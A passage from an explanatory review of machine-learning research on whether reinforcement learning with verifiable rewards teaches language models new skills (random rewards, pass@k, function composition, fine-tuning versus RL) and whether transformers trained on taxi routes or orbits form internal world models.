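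In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on its own line. A later OLMo-2 checkpoint scored 20.5% on real problems before training. After training on these prompts with random rewards, it scored 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When Mao and colleagues also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

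These prompts contained no mathematical question for the model to learn from or remember. The instruction alone made the model produce mathematical-looking answers, and random changes to how it did so sometimes made it much better at real problems. A large gain therefore does not require contamination with the test questions, although contamination may still explain much of Qwen's results on MATH-500. The accounts are compatible to that extent, but they conflict over whether clipping gives the changes a direction and whether a strong model can benefit reliably on problems it has never seen.

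### What a rising curve can prove

When a program checks answers accurately, a rising reward curve means that the model is answering more of the training questions correctly. It does not show that the model learned how to answer them from the rewards. The curve would also rise if the model adapted to the prompt, used a familiar method more often or recalled more stored answers.

A random-reward run helps to separate these possibilities, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a control. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. We cannot simply credit the 7.7-point difference to the information in the rewards, because correct rewards may produce some of the same improvement in a different way, as the rise and fall in the use of code suggests. But without the control, we would have had no reason to suspect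 that random rewards could produce most of the 29.1-point gain.

The control needs several runs because Mao and colleagues' results varied so much. It also needs fresh questions, to rule out stored answers, and a better prompt for the original model, to give a fair starting score and rule out adaptation to a prompt format. Neither measure alone would rule out both explanations.

The RandomCalculation experiment meets more of these conditions than the others. Its problems were new, random rewards did not reliably help, and correct rewards raised the model's performance above what Wu and colleagues considered the base model's upper limit. The information in the rewards made a difference in this experiment. However, higher accuracy at arithmetic does not by itself show whether the model acquired a new skill or became more reliable at one it already had.

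## Rewarded training that taught new combinations of skills

One way to find out whether reinforcement learning has given a model a new skill is to give the original model many attempts at each question. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen and Llama models. The models trained by RLVR did better with one attempt per question, but the original models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

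### Many attempts at one problem

The measure they used is called pass@k. A model attempts a problem k times and passes if at least one attempt is correct. Its pass@k on a benchmark is the proportion of problems it passes. If the attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 2% chance per attempt, pass@1 is 2%, but pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%.

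Nobody knows p in practice. Researchers therefore generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how likely a random selection of k attempts is to include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 3 out of 10 attempts are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection:

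| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's pass@1 on the training problems, but with 256 attempts per problem, it solved slightly fewer of them than before. With five other reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the original model's 69.1%. On MATH-500, the models trained with each of the six algorithms initially solved slightly more problems than the original in 256 attempts, but at most six more out of 500. The researchers trained one of these models for longer, and it then solved fewer than the original.

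The trained models also mostly solved problems that the original models could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and the original had solved 19 of these.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The overall pattern was the same for programming problems, where a model is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by guessing.

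### What pass@k can show

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on one to 100% and lowers its chance on the other to zero. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%. The curves cross as they did in Yue and colleagues' experiments, even though the model now always solves one of the problems. A fall in pass@256 shows that the model has stopped producing some solutions it used to find, but does not rule out that it also learned something.

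If training instead raised both chances from 2% to 90%, pass@256 would hardly change, because it was already near its maximum. Whether the model would have gained an ability depends on what counts as having one. By Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, a model does not understand a domain in which 98% of its attempts fail. Yue and colleagues asked whether the model could produce a correct solution at all. Even if it could, a user would need some way to recognise a correct solution among 256 attempts.

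Failing every attempt also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt has only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, so the measure is informative only for realistic numbers of attempts, k.

The best evidence of a new skill is therefore a kind of problem that the original model almost never solves in hundreds of attempts and the trained model often solves. Yue and colleagues found a wider range after distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than the original at every k. So their measure could detect a wider range, but it showed none after reinforcement learning.

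### Training on penalties alone

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose better among solutions it can already produce, it might not need to reward correct answers at all. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained some models only on correct answers, which received +1, and others only on wrong answers, which received −1. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had also improved with random rewards.

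| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Penalties alone raised pass@1 on MATH almost as much as GRPO did, without lowering pass@256. Training on rewards alone lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to only a few problems, since 53.3% is 16 problems and 46.7% is 14.

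Zhu and colleagues explain the result by calculating how one update changes the model's choice of the next token. The model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it writes a token with probability p and the answer is wrong, that token's score falls in proportion to p(1 − p), and the score of every other token rises in proportion to pq, where q is that other token's own probability. If the answer is right, the reward raises the written token's score and lowers the others in the same proportions.

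Suppose token A begins a wrong solution, and B and C begin two different correct ones. The relative changes in their scores are:

| What happened | A (probability 50%) | B (probability 30%) | C (probability 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote A and was penalised | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| The model wrote B and was rewarded | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |

The penalty makes both correct solutions more likely, and raises B's probability more because the model already favoured it. The reward for B makes C less likely, although C is also correct. Over many updates, rewards can therefore make the model favour one correct solution and lose others, which is consistent with the falling pass@256.

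A penalty contains no information about the right answer, so the improvement has to come from alternatives that the model already considered plausible. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine existing knowledge, and a second experiment supports this conclusion. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without long written reasoning, and it scores 94.5% on MATH when it reasons first. The researchers trained it in the mode without such reasoning. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, while rewards alone brought no improvement. The researchers already knew that the model had the ability, so the training only had to make it available in the other mode.

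*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

### Functions with meaningless names

Ordinary mathematics problems are poorly suited to testing for new skills, because nobody knows exactly what a model learned about them in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a task to control for this. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it or removing its vowels, and gave each a meaningless name such as func_16. The model had to predict the output of a function, or of several applied in turn, without running any code.

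They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, they showed it the code for one function at a time and asked it to work out the output step by step. They kept its correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. Fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, on a smaller, selected set of text. Because the prompts no longer included the code, the model had to learn what a function such as func_16 does from its name and the worked answers.

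In the second stage, the model was trained on compositions, in which the output of one function becomes the input of another. It received a reward of 1 if the final string was correct and 0 otherwise, and was given no worked examples. The researchers split the functions into two groups, using one for this training and the other for testing. The model had learned each test function individually but had never been trained to combine them.

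Two of the functions show what a composition involves. The function func_16 removes a letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts brackets around every character. To find func_15(func_16("hello")), the model starts with the inner function:

1. func_16("hello") = "helo"
2. func_15("helo") = "«h»«e»«l»«o»"

In the opposite order, func_15 gives "«h»«e»«l»«l»«o»". No two adjacent characters are the same, so func_16 leaves the string unchanged. The order therefore changes the answer. A model that treats the problem as a single function gets the first composition wrong, but it could get the second right by applying func_15 and ignoring func_16.

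### Deeper compositions than in training

Yuan and colleagues compared three kinds of second-stage training: reinforcement learning on single functions, reinforcement learning on compositions of two functions, and rejection fine-tuning on compositions of two functions. In rejection fine-tuning, the model repeatedly generated answers and then learned to imitate the correct ones. All the test problems below use functions held out of the second stage.

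| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, compositions of two | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, compositions of two | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on compositions of four functions from 1% to about 15%. Practising single functions raised accuracy on them to around 90% but did not teach the model to combine them. The model learned to do that only when it was rewarded on problems that required combining functions.

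The success is partial. If the model applied each function correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would solve 81% of compositions of two functions, 73% of three and 66% of four. Its actual accuracy falls much faster. Some functions make the string longer, so later steps may be harder than the single-function problems. The model may also lose track of longer procedures, as the models did when adding long numbers.

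The type of mistake also changed. The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify answers to problems with three functions. Before the second stage, more than half the answers ignored the composition, for instance by analysing only one function, and over a third misread how the functions were nested. These proportions stayed much the same after rejection fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning on single functions. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the composition, and the most common failure, at 55%, was following the structure correctly but getting one of the functions wrong.

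Yuan and colleagues also repeated the test with many attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the model's advantage over its earlier version shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems the advantage widened, and with five functions it grew from about 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. One would expect this widening if the model had learned a new skill. The earlier version seldom solved these harder problems even with a thousand attempts.

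They suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because their models could already solve most of the test problems, leaving little to learn. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B could not solve about a third of its training problems in 256 attempts, and reinforcement learning did not reduce that share. Reward can only reinforce answers the model produces, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, over 99% of groups fail completely. Compositions of two were easy enough for the model to earn some rewards, and the method it learned from them also worked on deeper compositions.

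### Carrying composition over to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the skill extended beyond strings by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. They taught some models the basic skills of Countdown by fine-tuning, then gave those models reinforcement learning only on the string functions.

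A model with the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to around 20%, and adding compositions of two functions raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model that had practised compositions solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none. A model that had learned to compose string functions but had no training in the basics of Countdown failed completely.

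The single-function run also used reinforcement learning, so the general effects of such training cannot easily explain the whole gain. Practising compositions helped with a different task. The model may have learned how composition works in general, or only a simpler habit such as writing down intermediate results.

### Explanations that remain

The model could not have answered by recalling pretraining text. The function names mean nothing outside the experiment, and the test prompts do not contain the code, so no web page could have contained the value of func_15(func_16("hello")). Holding functions out of the second stage also meant that the model could not have memorised the results of particular pairs.

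The experiment does not rule out that the model learned the general idea of composition in pretraining, since nested function calls are common in code. The first stage trained the model only on problems with a single function, which may have taught it to treat every problem that way. If so, reinforcement learning on pairs of functions corrected this tendency and let the model again use an ability it already had, much as penalties did for Qwen3-4B. The high rate of answers that ignored the composition is consistent with this. One could test the explanation by giving the original Llama the code for several functions and asking it to compose them.

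The dispute is also partly about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues count a skill as new if it lets a model combine existing abilities to solve problems it previously could not. By that definition, composing functions is a new skill even if the model already knew each function. Yue and colleagues look for reasoning that the original model would not produce. Both groups could accept that reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

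The comparison with rejection fine-tuning is also hard to interpret because part of the difference may come from penalties. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trained only on correct answers, some of which it may have reached by a faulty method, as when it ignores func_16 in the second example above. Reinforcement learning rewards such answers too, but it also penalises the same method on problems where that method gives a wrong answer.

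The task is artificial, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In real reasoning, it is seldom so clear where one skill ends and another begins.

### Practising parts and practising whole tasks

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied operations on data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound problem adds more steps. Deleting the item at position 0 then gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

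They trained one version of each model on single steps and another on compound problems, for the same number of training steps, and tested both on larger problems. Training on single steps improved performance on single steps but had little effect on compound problems, while training on compound problems improved performance on both. Compound problems contain more operations, so some of this advantage may come from extra practice, but that would not explain why good performance on single steps carried over so poorly.

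A score on separate skills is a poor guide to performance on a task that combines them, for two reasons that He and colleagues give. First, errors accumulate, so a model that gets 95% of steps right completes only about 21% of 30-step problems. Second, a sequence of operations produces intermediate lists or trees unlike those in the single-step training data.

The difference was greatest when a problem split into branches whose results had to be merged later. All versions were almost perfect on the single steps. On whole problems, the accuracy of the version trained on single steps quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The version trained on whole problems did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply with size, so even this training did not produce a procedure that worked regardless of length.

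*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly reports that reinforcement learning can extract reusable steps from compound examples and recombine them, and that models can generalise better from compound examples than from isolated steps. It recommends using fine-tuning to cover all the basic steps and reinforcement learning to practise new combinations, which is close to what Yuan and colleagues did.

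### Fine-tuning and changed rules

Yuan and colleagues' comparison agrees with an earlier claim that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers, leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning leads them to generalise. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by changing the rules of a task after training.

In the card game, the model has to make 24 from the values of four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a queen, a 2, a 3 and a 4, one solution under the old rule is 10 + 2 + 3 × 4. Under the new rule, the same calculation gives 26, so the model needs a different one, such as 12 × 2 × (4 − 3).

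In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, did both tasks in words alone and with images. The navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps.

| Task with the changed rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
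| Cards, with images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse in every case, and reinforcement learning made it better. The model may still have been able to navigate after its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. If it kept answering "north" when the new rule required "left", it would score close to zero even if its reasoning identified the correct direction. On the card game, reinforcement learning raised scores by only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time.

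Chu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, to make the format of its answers stable, so the model received both kinds of training. During reinforcement learning, it could also revise an answer after feedback from a checker, and allowing more revisions improved generalisation. The comparison therefore involves more than the difference between imitation and reward.

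Two studies from 2026 support the general direction of the result. He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on perfect step-by-step solutions written by a program. The model did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning worked better. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) used four established tests of whether a model can understand new combinations of familiar parts. In one, the model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions.

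Fu and Liu fine-tuned the models, then added reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact answer. On the longest commands, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 18.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 18.4% to 22.7%. Gains on the other tests ranged from 0.3 to about 4 points. Reinforcement learning made little difference when the models had several attempts. It mainly moved the correct answer into first place, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Tests of composition therefore do not always show the much larger effect seen in the string experiment.

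Fine-tuning also works better with better examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites work in which small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions reasoned better than models trained by reinforcement learning. This fits Yue and colleagues' result for distillation. The claim that "SFT memorises" is too broad, since the outcome depends on the examples, the starting model and how the test differs from the training.

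### From checkable answers to conversation

Most of what people ask language models has no single answer that a program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked whether improvements carry over between checkable tasks and open conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each and varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. For some copies, a program checked the final answer, and for others, a reward model scored the whole response without a reference answer. A reward model is a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

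| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an answer checker improved conversation, but by much less than training on conversation did. General-Reasoner-4B, a model trained with 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored about the same in conversation as the mathematics model. A checker looks only at the final answer, so it cannot reward the other qualities that make a response useful. (Another language model judged the conversations, and the difference remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting.)

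In the opposite direction, the model trained on conversation did about as well on MATH-500 and in programming as the one rewarded for correct mathematics. Better formatting does not explain this, because only 1.8% of the original model's MATH-500 answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format. Faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0% after training on conversation. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning.

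The result also fits the view that much of the gain came from abilities the model already had. If rewards for conversation and rewards for correct mathematics produce nearly the same score, the score is little evidence of what the model learned from either. A run with random rewards would be a useful control here too. The model trained with the answer checker did slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on three years of AIME questions against 11.7% for the model trained on conversation.

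## Taxi routes and orbits as tests for a model of the world

A model that composes functions has learned a procedure. Some researchers think pretraining can teach something larger, a world model, meaning an internal representation of the things the training text describes and how they change. If they are right, a model trained on driving directions would contain a map of the city even though nobody showed it one. Researchers test this idea in settings where they know the correct world model exactly, such as the streets of Manhattan or the motion of planets around a star.

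### A city in turn-by-turn directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points from records of taxi rides and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each example listed the origin, the destination and the moves between them as compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". The training data included no map or coordinates.

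One model learned from shortest routes, and another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the streets.

By ordinary standards, all three models did well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were as short as possible. Almost 100% of single moves were legal, meaning a street led in that direction from the current intersection.

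But a model can make legal moves without keeping track of where it is. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game like Connect Four on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

### Two tests at one intersection

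Suppose two taxis have the same destination and both reach intersection A, one by driving north and then east, the other by driving east and then north. The same continuations are then legal for both. The compression test checks whether the model's output reflects this. It collects continuations in which the model gives every move a probability above 1% after one route, then checks whether every move also gets a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair of routes scores 1 if all the continuations pass and 0 if any fails.

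The distinction test uses routes to different places. Suppose a taxi can go north or east from A, and also from another intersection, B. After going north, it can turn east but not west if it started at A, and west but not east if it started at B. No single move tells A and B apart, so a model that confused them would still make a legal next move every time. The sequence "north, east" tells them apart because it is legal only from A.

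Recall is the share of such sequences that the model accepts after a route to A and rejects after a route to B. If the map has ten and the model gets two right, its recall is 0.2. Precision is the share of the sequences the model treats as legal only from A that really are legal only from A.

| Training routes | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
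| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told places apart almost perfectly, but in half of the cases it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4, which solved every seating puzzle that had a single answer. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 often accepted different further clues, which gave it a compression score of 0.21.

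The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The drawing program used real streets where it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether random errors alone could explain this, the researchers added them to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

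The researchers tested how the models handled detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal move that still left a valid route to the destination. When 1% of moves were replaced at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half of its moves were replaced at random, but 74% when three-quarters were. That 74% dropped to 51% when each replacement was the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability.

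### A map inside the same model

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and challenged that conclusion for this model.

Beckmann and colleagues first found a pattern of activity for each intersection by averaging the model's activity whenever the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. On new rides, the closest pattern identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time. A probe in the 2024 study had already been right 99% of the time. A map also has to show how places connect, so they trained a probe for each of the eight directions to identify the intersection that a move would lead to. At intersections left out of this training, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves, including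 moves the taxi did not take. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right 0.03% of the time.

The researchers next tested whether the model uses these patterns. Suppose the destination is one move north of intersection X and one move east of intersection T. When the taxi reached X, they subtracted the pattern for X from the model's activity and added the pattern for T. The directions in the prompt still led to X, but a model that relied on the pattern should now go east. In 200 such cases, the model made the right move for T 93% of the time. It never made that move without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when they added the pattern for a random intersection instead.

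They also disabled parts of the computation, including one that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. Without it, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random part of the same size had no such effect. The model thus uses different mechanisms to stay on the streets and to head for its destination.

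Another experiment showed that the model updates a running estimate of its position rather than recalculating it from the whole list of moves. After the researchers erased the position patterns from earlier points in rides of 27 to 34 moves, they could read the current position correctly only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Restoring just the last six positions raised this to 91.7%.

### Why a model with a map leaves the road

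Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to interference rather than a poor map. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap because most of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the pattern for another can dominate, and the model may make a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one.

Many of these mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. If the model briefly confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal, and its memory of recent positions can correct the error.

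The signal is weakest when a taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which was rare in training. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the destination was typically 32 moves from the origin, compared with 9 in the training data. Taxis that had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides and 5.4% of positions in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the test. More than half of the departures from the map happened at these positions.

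This also changes how to read the compression score, because in this model the low score mainly reflected trouble later in the ride. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection from the model's activity at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. They then kept the routes but moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the intersection where the routes met remained readable in almost every case.

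As a final check, they strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after each move:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with unlikely detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

### How much of the first conclusion survives

It is no longer plausible that the random-walk model lacks a map. The edits at X are the strongest evidence that it has one, just as deleting frequencies was the strongest evidence for the modular-addition circuit.

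The behavioural finding still holds. Vafa and colleagues define a model as having recovered a world model if it can produce all the valid sequences and no others, and this one fails that definition whatever it contains. The dispute is partly about the difference between having an ability and displaying it. The repair was also incomplete, and it required researchers who knew the true position to supply it after every move. The repair shows that the model can use a clear signal, but not that it could produce one by itself.

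Beckmann and colleagues could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the random-walk model, but only 12.7% and 17.1% in the two models trained on shortest routes. The probes for streets also did badly in those two models, at 23.5% and 12.2%. Both models did, however, have a working compass.

So the original conclusion holds for the models that were best at the useful task. The shortest-route model found the best route 97% of the time with a good sense of direction and a poor map. Shortest routes never involve recovering from a wrong turn, so training on them did little to make the model represent streets off the best route. Training on random walks did more to make a model represent those streets, and the model with the better map was also far more resistant to detours.

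### Training that improves the maps

To encourage better maps, researchers have also changed what training penalises. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a small network that predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the next token. Training penalises errors in this prediction as well as in the usual token prediction. The current state has to contain a usable summary of the route so far, because the small network cannot look back at earlier moves. After training, the model can generate routes without the small network.

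A model trained with NextLat on the Manhattan random walks scored 0.71 on compression, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. With random detours at three-quarters of moves, 95% of its routes were valid, compared with 85% for ordinary training. The reconstructed map still contained false streets, but they were few and mostly local.

Longer training may explain much of the progress since 2024. The original model was trained on the data only once. Teoh and colleagues trained every model on the data six times because performance was still improving after the first pass. With six passes, even ordinary training beat the earlier scores of 0.50 on compression and 74% on detours.

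Beckmann and colleagues compared the two methods in smaller models. With NextLat, the probes for streets were right 94.8% of the time, up from 81.9% with ordinary training, but success with detours rose by only one percentage point, to 78.5%. The smaller model with ordinary training had no better a map than the original large one, but it drove more reliably because it lost track of its position about a third as often.

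Another approach is to train a model to predict several future moves at once. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that this makes the model's internal states more similar for routes that have the same future, which is what the compression test checks for. But it can also create false connections. In a small example, they trained a model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D, which appears in neither path. Because C and D both lead to E, the penalty for failing to predict E encouraged a step to either one.

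Their remedy adds penalties when a distant prediction differs from the internal state the model later reaches or from the token that actually occurs. On artificial street networks, they measured how similar the model's states were on different routes with the same goal and next position. The similarity was 0.22 with ordinary training, 0.32 when the model predicted four moves at once, and 0.38 with the remedy. They also report improvements on the Manhattan routes.

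### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from geometric patterns in their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a law that also applied to new problems. The force between a star and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore reduces the force to a quarter.

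In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planet positions, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

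They then retrained the model on small new tasks and looked at how it answered cases the training examples didn't cover, to see what it tends to rely on. In 100 tasks, the correct answer depended only on the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics: masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the model had relied on these, it would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

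In the most direct version, the new task was to predict the force itself. The researchers retrained the model on the orbits of our own solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of other systems:

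| Sample | Formula for the predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(eᵐ²)), where the exponent is m₂ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. In those three, the force also varies by less than a factor of two whatever the masses, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1.

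The task was feasible. A simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, led to Newton's law in all five samples. The model also did not have to guess a planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's own orbit, because the retraining data included two known forces from every test system. That left only the distance to account for. The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula, m₁/eʳ, was again wrong.

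The formulas show that the model's predictions after retraining did not follow Newton's law. They do not show that the model contained five laws, because a program that searches for formulas will return one even for erratic predictions, and slightly different errors may produce a very different formula. Vafa and colleagues say only that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample.

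They also used the board game Othello to look for what models might be relying on instead. When they retrained a model to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the right one. They suggest that models group together situations with the same legal continuations. Such grouping doesn't show that the finer distinctions are missing, because the taxi model groups intersections in the same way and can still tell nearly all of them apart.

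### Retraining that may destroy what it is meant to find

Retraining changes the model, so a failure afterwards might be a result of the test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make this objection. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared retraining with a linear probe that reads the force from the unaltered model. They used 50 sets of test orbits from outside the training distribution:

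| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of the unaltered model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe of the input positions alone | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

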